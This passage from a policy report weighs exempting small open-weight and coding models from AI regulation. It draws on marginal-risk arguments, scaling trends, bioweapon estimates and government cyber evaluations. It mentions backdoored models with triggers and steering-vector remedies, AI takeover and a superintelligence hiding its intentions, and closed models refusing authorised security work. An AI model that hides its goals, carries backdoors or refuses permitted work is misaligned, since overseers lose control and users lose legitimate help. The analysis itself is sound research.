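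The proposal depends on remedies carrying over from small models to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to misbehave whenever its input contained a trigger. The researchers then found a steering vector (a pattern added to the model's internal activity) that almost always stopped the misbehaviour. When they translated the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%. In a second experiment, vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked in one with 8 billion. These results are encouraging, but Kimi K3 is 350 times larger than the 8-billion-parameter model, and Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only at frontier scale.

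They estimate the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, which looks too low. Most of that pays for 5,700 hours of processor time. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for a 2025 data-centre chip, that is enough to train on roughly 170 billion tokens. Alibaba trained its general Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion, about a hundred times as many. An analog trained on all of a frontier model's data would therefore cost millions of dollars, which a frontier laboratory could still afford.

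The proposal supports openness for small models but not a blanket exemption. Five per cent of Kimi K3 would be 140 billion parameters, far too many for one graphics card. An analog would also gain skill from a frontier system through distillation, and Upadhyay and colleagues would require the laboratory to complete a security evaluation before publishing the analog.

### Small steps can add up

If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last, the total risk can rise a long way without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose a regulator allows any model that raises the risk by no more than 2% over the most dangerous public one. After 35 releases that each add the full 2%, the risk has doubled. The essay *Marginal risk is BS* adds that a developer can pass any such test by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month together add 10% a month.

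*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with only the technology available in 2023, or with what is available today, including the most dangerous models. Company policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging an open release against the developer's previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

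Companies have already begun to use competitors' models as a baseline for judging risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors' models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that a company can easily misjudge a rival's model, and that one careless developer could lead many others to lower their standards at once.

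Small models contribute less to this process than large ones do. A model with 30 billion parameters that is weaker than Kimi K3 does not raise the level of existing risk that the next large developer can cite. But it may raise the capability of the models people can run at home, and a long series of exempt models could raise it considerably. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would reveal the trend. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for harms that already exist, such as cyberattacks, but with a clearly defined baseline and the increase stated in absolute terms, since the same 5% rise means many more extra deaths for a common cause, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as sharks.

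A fixed baseline cannot decide every case either. A small model might be dangerous by 2023 standards even though stronger ones have been public for a year, and withholding it would then achieve little. Comparison with today's models is more useful for deciding on a single release. A government can use the 2023 baseline to measure how far total risk has risen and work out how much defence it needs to build.

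### Published weights stay public while methods improve

A test before release measures what people can do with a model using the methods available at the time. Better fine-tuning data or agent software may later get more capability from the same weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore maintains that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow, and recommends retesting when predefined triggers are met. Retesting can warn defenders, but the developer cannot withdraw the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes every step before release more important.

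Supporters of an exemption can reply that most new methods also work on newer models. Someone with a better way to build a hacking agent in 2026 has little reason to use a coding model from 2024 when stronger ones are free. An old model's marginal risk will therefore usually fall over time, even if new methods make it more capable.

This reply assumes that stronger open models will keep appearing. If governments later restricted new releases, the models already published would be the best ones criminals could get, and every improvement in method would increase what criminals could do with them. A sensible exemption would leave a safety margin by excluding models that score just below a danger threshold.

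### Coding skill, hacking skill and the defenders

Finding a security flaw to repair it takes much the same work as finding one to exploit it, so a developer cannot easily build a model that is excellent at repairing flaws but useless to attackers. Specialisation in code may therefore raise the risk of cyberattack even as it lowers other risks. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need AI with offensive skill, and that filtered training data and refusals will not stop attackers who control open-weight models.

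One of the main disputes in the field is whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The industry letter published by Microsoft argues that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes Nvidia's warning that defenders who cannot run and adapt advanced AI on their own machines lose time when speed matters most. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that only one organisation can repair a closed codebase, while attackers can probe it from outside. In July 2026, closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests for help during an intrusion, so it turned to a Chinese open model. Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial models also regularly refuse security testers' requests, even when the client has authorised the work in writing.

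Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that attackers gain more. His main example, in the statement from Anthropic, is that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccination campaign takes years. On cyberattacks, the blogger TheZvi objects in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that giving the "good guy" and the "bad guy" the same model is already a bad outcome, and that policy should aim to keep defenders ahead. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that while open models lag behind closed ones, defenders with access to the closed ones can find and repair flaws before everyone has the same tools.

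Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of the cyber risk depended on such a lead. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers from a joint warning in June 2026 that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries no longer believe governments can keep powerful offensive AI in benign hands. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI may change cyber conflict and finds no single answer to which side gains.

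The case for exempting small models is fairly good. Well-funded defenders have already had time to prepare for most of what a model well behind the closed frontier offers attackers, and a hospital or small software company can use such a model on private code. The case is weaker for software that nobody updates, because attackers can exploit an old flaw in it for years after a fix comes out.

### Cheap models in great numbers

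A small model costs little to run, so an attacker can try it on many targets. Zhuo and colleagues argue that this changes the economics of hacking. Sophisticated attacks used to need scarce human experts, who concentrated on valuable victims. An agent can work through thousands of targets and make a profit even if it nearly always fails. For example, a model that breaks into one target in 1,000 at five cents an attempt costs its user $50 per victim, while a better model that breaks into one in 100 at a dollar an attempt costs $100 per victim.

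This is a serious objection to size limits, because the weaker model in the example is more dangerous per dollar. But cheap repetition only helps if the model sometimes succeeds. If an attack needs twenty steps and the model can never manage the twelfth, another million attempts will not help. Criminals have also long used simple automated tools to scan the internet for known flaws, so the model should be compared with those tools. Defenders can repeat their searches cheaply too, although they have to find every serious flaw and an attacker needs only one. An evaluator who wants to exempt a small model should therefore give it many attempts at each task and report the cost per success as well as the success rate.

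### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

The most serious objection to open release concerns biological weapons. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make such weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. By amateurs he meant people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. He compared a world where such models are open with one where they exist only as closed models with good safeguards.

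Expected deaths are an average over possible futures, and in most of them no such pandemic happens. Greenblatt's example of a fairly lethal pandemic was COVID-19, which he put at around 30 million deaths. He thought that open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies either an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of worse pandemics. He called the estimate quite uncertain. It depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people want to commit bioterrorism and on whether early attacks would inspire others.

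At $1 million to $10 million a life, the expected damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open release could match that. He still concluded that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because he worried more that AI systems would later escape human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and thought open models would reduce it by letting outside researchers study and modify capable systems and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He did not want to campaign for these releases, which he described as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thought people worried about takeover should not campaign against them. He would change his mind about models that could greatly speed up AI research, or copy themselves and survive without human help.

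Someone can accept Greenblatt's estimate of deaths and still reach the opposite conclusion if they think takeover is much less likely than he does, or doubt that open models reduce that risk. Greenblatt himself wrote that the trade would probably not make sense if society were going to handle later risks well.

The estimate applies to any model with a given level of capability, regardless of its number of parameters. A small model that could give amateurs the same help would do as much harm as a large one, and perhaps more, because more people could run it in private. A huge model without the ability would cause none of these deaths. Size and biological skill are only loosely related. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical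 laboratory knowledge, and about level with Kimi K2, which has roughly eight times as many parameters.

One commenter on Greenblatt's estimate argued that small models still deserve separate treatment. The commenter found that safety researchers had used open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but found little sign that they had used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models. Small models would also reach the dangerous level later, so society could get most of the research benefit before then. And a developer could remove virology, or all biology, from a small model's training data without losing many customers, because people who need that knowledge prefer large models. Someone replied that researchers also used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to bigger ones. Removing virology would suit coding models particularly well, since few programmers need it.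 But it would not reduce the risk of cyberattack, because a developer cannot remove code from a coding model's training data.

### Waiting for the first small disaster

Scott Alexander takes a neutral position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published the month after the industry letter. He expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long run but would not put political effort into restricting them now. He argues that people are reluctant to make sacrifices to prevent a disaster but react strongly once a small one has happened. He concludes that campaigners should demand early action only where the first warning would come too late. He thinks takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

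Alexander thinks criminals might do billions of dollars of damage by hacking with open models, but that governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He worries more about bioterrorism, though he notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He argues that AI would double the effectiveness of such attacks before it multiplied it by a thousand, and he expects the first AI-assisted deaths to bring a ban. The best counterargument, which he raises himself, is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He thinks it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as they became deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments enough to make them act.

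A ban after the first disaster would leave every earlier model in circulation. Any further harm would depend on how capable the best of those models were, a problem Alexander says little about. His policy is therefore safer for small models than for the largest open ones, provided the small ones really are weaker. By contrast, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

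### Two standards of proof

People on both sides ask for "credible evidence", but they can mean opposite things by it. One standard exempts a model if there is **no credible evidence of danger**, so the model stays unrestricted until somebody shows that it adds serious harm, even if nobody has tested it. The other exempts a model only if there is **credible evidence of no danger**. An untested model fails this standard, because somebody has to test it or at least give good reasons to believe it lacks the dangerous ability.

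Özcan and colleagues come close to the stricter standard, since they would let developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that the developers can effectively mitigate its risks. But they apply this rule to advanced models, accept size as a rough proxy for capability, and advise against treating all open-weight models alike. Amodei's proposal also covers only sufficiently capable models. Neither proposal would require a full safety evaluation of every small coding model, so both need a less demanding check to decide which models to evaluate fully.

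A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability, before any test, that a model is dangerous. Let *H* be the harm its release would add if it is, *B* the benefit of releasing it, and *T* the cost of a test. If the test is always right, and the developer withholds any model that fails, testing is worthwhile when:

***p* × (*H* − *B*) > *T***

Suppose a test costs $200,000, including the cost of delay, and releasing the model brings $5 million in benefits. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented.

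| Model | Probability of danger | Added harm if dangerous | Expected gain from testing | Worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small coding model | 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | About $10,000 | No |
| Small model trained to break into computers | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | About $10 million | Yes |
| The same, but an equally good one is already public | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | No |
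| Ordinary small model that might help cause a pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | About $1 million | Yes |

If a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in harm, testing is worth its cost when the probability of danger is above about 1 in 5,000. Below that, a regulator does better to presume the model safe. That presumption is much harder to defend when the possible harm is a pandemic, even if the probability is tiny. By the marginal-risk argument, testing is worth less if an equally dangerous model is already public, because releasing another adds less harm.

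Real tests make mistakes. If this one missed a fifth of dangerous models and wrongly failed one harmless model in 20, the break-even probability would rise to about 1 in 1,800, because false alarms would deprive society of some useful models. Adding a cheap first check would lower the break-even probability. Suppose a $2,000 screen flags every dangerous model and sends one harmless model in 20 on to a full test that makes no mistakes. The average cost for a harmless model is then $12,000, and the break-even probability is about 1 in 83,000.

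The calculation also leaves out who pays for the test and who bears the risk. A university may have no way to recover the $200,000 cost of testing a model that it gives away, so it might not publish the model at all, and the public would lose the whole benefit. A developer that skips the test saves the money while other people bear most of the risk. Public funding for tests of small models would reduce both problems. Estimating the probability of danger would still require evidence about what models of a given size and specialisation can do.

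## Whether size and specialisation predict dangerous capability

A regulator who wants to exempt most small coding models without testing each one needs an easy way to tell which might be dangerous. Size is a reasonable guide among models released in the same year and built with similar methods. It becomes less reliable over time, because new small models keep reaching scores that once required a far larger model. Specialisation is harder to interpret because its effect depends on the training material. Further training on security material can lift a small model well above others of its size, while training on ordinary bug fixes may do little for its hacking ability.

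### Why capability rises with compute

A language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows and trains on more text. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, give the usual formula for this "scaling law":

**L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the remaining constants by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. Google's DeepMind did this in 2022 with more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. More training compute lets a developer increase N, D or both. A developer who uses it sensibly gets a lower error and can forecast the improvement before training starts. Lawmakers could therefore treat compute as a stand-in for capability.

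However, the formula forecasts errors in text rather than success at tasks. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) connects the two with an S-shaped curve. While the error is high, models do no better than guessing. As the error falls, the score climbs steeply over a short range, then levels off near its maximum. A modest drop in error can therefore make a useless model useful, so it is hard to predict from the formula's smooth curve when a particular ability will appear.

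The constants also hold for only one way of training. When developers find better data or methods, the same N and D give a lower error.

### What has weakened the link

Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly training methods were improving. They trained small reference models and used them, together with larger public ones, to estimate how big a reference model would have to be to reach a given score. A model's "capability density" is that estimate divided by the model's actual size, so a 10-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Across 29 open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a MiniCPM model with 2.4 billion parameters matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier.

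Developers also train small models for much longer than they used to. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that training data per active parameter has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Recent models use about 20 times as much data per parameter as DeepMind's 2022 study recommended. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was trained on about 730 tokens per parameter. This extra training counts towards a compute threshold but not towards a size limit.

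Distillation can raise a model's ability without changing its size. Alibaba's general Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, released in September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Four months later, DeepSeek released a model of the same size and family, distilled from its much larger R1, that scored 62%. Both scores are listed by Epoch AI. Some of the gain came from reasoning at length before answering, which the smaller model learned from R1. Distillation doesn't always work this well. Xiao and colleagues found that the usual methods of compressing a large model produced small ones with a lower density than the original.

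A finished model can perform better when the user lets it work for longer. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents descriptions of 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects and asked them to write an input that triggered each flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on 7.7% with its "thinking" mode off and 22.0% with it on, though Claude Sonnet 4 improved only slightly. Running models for longer is also getting cheaper. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI found that the cost of answering GPQA questions to a fixed standard falls about 13-fold a year.

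Models with few active parameters are a particular problem for compute thresholds. In April 2025 Alibaba released two reasoning models of almost the same total size. Qwen3-32B, a dense model, scored 66.8% on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters and used roughly a tenth of the training compute per token, scored 62%, and an updated version reached 71% in July. A limit on total size would treat the two models alike, which roughly fits their similar scores, while a compute threshold could separate them.

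### What small models still lack

Small models have not become better at recalling facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If knowledge had followed the densing law, accuracy for a model of a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month, but it rose by 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. Developers have trained small models to reason better, but storing a fact still seems to take a certain amount of space in the weights.

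A size limit has some justification where the danger lies in rare knowledge. The justification is weaker for an agent that can search the web or read a folder of papers, and weaker still for hacking, since the attacker often has the target's code and manuals.

### The lag on one graphics card

Epoch AI's latest estimate for home hardware, from August 2025, compares the best closed models with open models that fit on a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The small models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was six months on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, seven on GPQA Diamond and twelve on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct is at the upper end of that range. In November 2024 it scored 42% on GPQA Diamond, the same as OpenAI's GPT-4 preview from a year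 before. The original GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, had scored 31%.

The real lag is probably longer. Epoch AI itself warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models of every size on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

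The gap may also have grown since 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla chart with data to 1 September 2026. In that chart, the best open model that ran on one GPU scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points below the top. The gap was 16 points in Epoch AI's 2025 table, but the index has changed since then, so the comparison is rough. If Mozilla counted data-centre chips as "one GPU", the gap for a gaming card is wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that scarcer chips and stronger defences against distillation could leave Chinese models of any size nine months behind.

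A six-month lag looks too short for hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open model of any size trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months in cyber ability. The British institute AISI had earlier measured four to seven months. A model that fits on one card can't be closer to the frontier than the best open model is.

### What the lag does to a fixed size limit

Epoch AI's figure measures how long small models took to match past frontier models. A lawmaker who writes a size limit needs to know how long small models will take to match today's frontier models. The two are equal only if the gap is steady. If it is widening, small models will take longer than Epoch AI's figure suggests.

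Two rough estimates suggest that small models will trail the best closed models by around two years. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2, a leading open model of June 2026, in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already several months behind the best closed models. The densing law leads to a similar estimate. Kimi K3 has 70 times as many parameters as a 40-billion limit allows, so matching it within that limit would take about six doublings of density, or 20 months. Kimi K3 also trailed the best closed models. The table applies these lags to two closed Anthropic models, Mythos Preview (April 2026) and Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Artificial Analysis index in November.

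| Assumed lag | One card matches Mythos Preview | One card matches Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | October 2026 | May 2027 |
| 12 months | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 24 months | April 2028 | November 2028 |

The earliest date in the table has passed. It was almost certainly too early for hacking, because in mid-October the best open model of any size had only matched the best closed models from March or April. But on any of these assumptions, models within a 40-billion-parameter limit would have today's frontier abilities within about two years.

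Lowering the limit would not work for long. At one doubling every 3.3 months, density grows about twelvefold a year. To hold capability steady, lawmakers would have to cut a limit of 40 billion parameters to about 3 billion after one year and below 300 million after two, which would exclude nearly every useful coding model from the exemption. The models that fit within a hardware limit would change too, because compression lets larger models run on the same machine. Hackaday's *LLM Moats Quickly Evaporating* (2026) describes compressed versions of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 that run on machines with 32 gigabytes of memory or less. One extremely compressed version fits in 16 gigabytes, with mixed results.

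By the time a home computer can run something like Fable 5.2, defenders will have had such models for a year or two. That head start lowers the marginal risk of cyberattacks but does much less to protect people from a pandemic.

### Coding skill and hacking skill

Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Newer models are usually better at everything, which raises these figures, so the link may be weaker among models of the same age.

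The study had no separate category for cybersecurity, so the 0.68 figure is only weak evidence of how closely coding and hacking ability are related. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which explains its indexes for particular skills, notes that the general index contained almost no cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to build a cyber index.

More direct evidence comes from CyberGym, where skill at repairing software carried over badly to triggering flaws in it. Wang and colleagues tested models fine-tuned to repair software, and none triggered more than 2.0% of the flaws, while the best general model run without thinking triggered 17.9%. Repairs in the standard coding tests often involve a small change in one place, but to trigger a flaw, an agent has to work out how an input travels through a program that may have thousands of files. These results are from 2025, and frontier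 models have since come close to the maximum score on CyberGym, so they are no evidence that today's coding models would do as badly.

*TOSSS* (2026), which tests whether models choose secure code over vulnerable code, found that coding models did not necessarily score well. Larger models did not always score higher either. Mistral's small coding model Codestral scored 0.68 on C and C++ code, while the much larger Mistral Large scored 0.48, about what guessing would give.

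Developers nevertheless describe hacking skill as a result of general progress. The *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's security laboratory, calls Mythos Preview's ability to find unknown flaws and build chains of exploits "emergent". ProjectDiscovery, which sells security tools, studied only general-purpose models in *Watching Agents Work* and concluded that the skill was there "before anyone set out to build for it". It reviewed 54 failed attacks. The model targeted the right bug but could not complete the attack in 46 of them, and failed to find the bug in only one.

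These findings are consistent with each other if hacking draws on several abilities, including reading unfamiliar code, reasoning over many steps and recovering from errors. Broad training improves all of them, whereas fine-tuning for one repair benchmark may not. The label "coding model" covers models trained in either way. A modern one such as Cohere's North Mini Code, which was trained as an agent on tens of thousands of varied tasks, is closer to a broadly trained model than the repair models of 2025 were.

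Size may also matter more for some parts of an attack than for others. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits for software flaws, but the evidence for an advance in finding flaws was less clear. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but a small model that can recognise flaws would still save an attacker some work.

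### Small models trained for security

CyberPal 2.0 shows how far specialisation can take a small model. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2025) describe this family of models, which they built at IBM in sizes from 4 to 20 billion parameters. They started with open models from Alibaba and OpenAI and about 400,000 security questions and answers. Experts set out the reasoning steps for each type of task, and a larger open model rewrote the answers to follow those steps, using evidence from documents and web searches.

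One test asked models to match reports of vulnerabilities to the type of weakness involved. CyberPal's 20-billion-parameter model came first and its 4-billion-parameter model second, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini and Google's Sec-Gemini v1. On general knowledge of cyber threats, only Sec-Gemini v1 did better than the CyberPal models.

Producing such a model can take little extra training. Alibaba made XekRung-8B by training Qwen3-8B on 5 billion tokens of security text, about one seven-thousandth of what it had used to train the original model. After further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, its average on 15 security benchmarks rose from 72% to 81%. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 78%. XekRung lost less than one percentage point on general benchmarks.

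CyberPal and XekRung are meant for defenders, and the tests mostly measure analysis and knowledge. A model that sorts vulnerability reports correctly may still be unable to break into a network. Also, apart from Sec-Gemini, the models CyberPal was compared with were general models from 2024 and early 2025. But the results show that a size limit can be a poor guide to a specialised model's ability on a narrow task with good training data, and some tasks in an attack are narrow.

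Tan and colleagues go further and argue that bigger models eventually become worse at security. They suggest that a large model is so good at predicting what an input should look like that it in effect corrects the oddity that reveals an attack. In a family of models trained on the same text, the internal patterns for normal and malicious web requests became more similar as size increased. Among twelve current models, medium-sized ones scored best on a security test.

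The evidence for a general law is weak. A model may still easily tell apart two patterns that are close together, and the twelve models differ in much more than size. The formula that produces the peak is an assumption, as stated in the paper. The theory is also about noticing attacks, so even if it is right, it gives no reason to think large models are worse at carrying them out.

### Models of DNA and proteins

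Biological-sequence models are the clearest case of small, specialised models that may deserve more scrutiny than larger general ones. They learn from DNA or protein sequences as language models learn from text, and they can propose new sequences. In 2025 the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, published the weights of Evo 2, a DNA model. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, which implies roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That puts it at the edge of what this report calls small and well below most legal thresholds for general models. Biden's order was an exception because it set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

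Evo 2 can't hold a conversation or fix a program, so it would look harmless on the tests of general ability that identify frontier language models. Its developers still saw a risk, so they excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data.

These models mainly help people with expertise, because someone must still judge a proposed sequence, make it and test it in a laboratory. That limits the danger from amateurs, and medical researchers have good uses for the same ability. Coding models lack this barrier. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) points out that they can return a harmful program that runs as written, and concludes that they should meet a higher standard of refusal than chat assistants. Users can remove refusals from open-weight models, so the same concern is a reason to measure what those models can do.

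### What an average trend cannot show

Individual models can be far from the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability when it appeared, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If small models trail the frontier by a year on average, one that was seven months ahead of its own trend would be only five months behind the frontier. No one could reliably identify such a model from the average lag, its size or its training compute.

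Measurement also introduces errors. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI finding that changing only the software around a model moved one coding score by up to 15 percentage points. A small model can therefore look weak because the tester used poor tools. It can also look too strong if the test environment can be gamed, and The Decoder gives IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter coding model that beat much larger ones, as an example. Epoch AI's cyber index cannot show whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability, because it puts every skill on a scale that rises at the same overall pace.

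Trends still help developers and regulators make an initial estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous, and decide which models to check first. The estimate can be low for an ordinary coding model that is a year or more behind the frontier on private tests. Developers and regulators have reason to start with a higher one for a model of the same size that was trained on exploits, distilled from a frontier system or built to design biological sequences.

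## Capability tests of open models in cybersecurity

Trends can suggest which models to check first, but only testing can show whether a particular model can attack computers. Governments have tested the largest open models. By autumn 2026, the best of these could write working exploits for the engine of a widely used web browser, and one had completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. Nearly all the evidence on small models comes from security companies. Many small models can recognise a flaw in a short piece of code or carry out a simple attack on a practice website, but very little published evidence covers how they perform in longer attacks.

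### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and completing an attack

Breaking into a company takes several kinds of work. An attacker has to find a flaw in a piece of software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner did not intend. A working exploit often gives control of only one program or machine, so the attacker still has to reach whatever is valuable, usually through other machines and accounts.

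A model can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. In tests by the security company Forescout, every model completed two vulnerability research tasks, but only half wrote a simple exploit on their own, and only two wrote an exploit in a more complex case. A claim that a model "can hack" therefore means little unless it specifies which job the model did and how much of the rest a person had already done.

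Evaluators mostly use two kinds of test, narrow tasks and cyber ranges. A narrow task tests one skill. For example, the model might have to trigger a known flaw in a program, and software then checks whether it succeeded. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model starts with limited access and has to reach a goal many steps away by itself.

A model that passes a narrow task has the skill to do it once somebody else has picked the target and defined the problem. Someone who knows how to run an attack could hand that part of the work to the model, but the model may be unable to plan the attack. Failure on a large set of easy narrow tasks is fairly reassuring, because a model that cannot do the parts of an attack is unlikely to manage the whole. A pass on a cyber range is stronger evidence of danger, but only against the defences in that range, and most ranges include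 few. Failure on a range is hard to interpret, because the model may lack a hacking skill or may lose track of a long job. An attacker could compensate for losing track with better software or by stepping in when the model gets stuck.

### How far the large open models trail

In July 2026, the British institute AISI used both kinds of test to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that AISI chose because they might be the best open models at hacking.

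The narrow part had 70 tasks in areas such as cryptography, website security and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 required one to three years' experience, 19 required three to ten years, and the last 8 required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, and this held at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

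For the range, AISI used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 on average, about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even when it was new. AISI concluded from the two parts together that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months.

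The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. One Opus run cost as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs, although V4-Pro usually didn't get as far. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28.

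AISI acknowledges several limits to the study. It did not look for the best prompts or tools for each open model, so it probably underestimated the models' abilities slightly, and it did not try further training. Its conclusions about ranges rest on fewer tests than its conclusions about narrow tasks. The range had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain such a long task.

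### Kimi K3 and the models after it

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together in the week before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on The Last Ones and a narrow benchmark, ExploitBench. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit as it progresses from triggering a flaw to running code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result.

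Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, both largely from partial credit. Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average. On the 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. However, one of Kimi K3's ten runs completed every step. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

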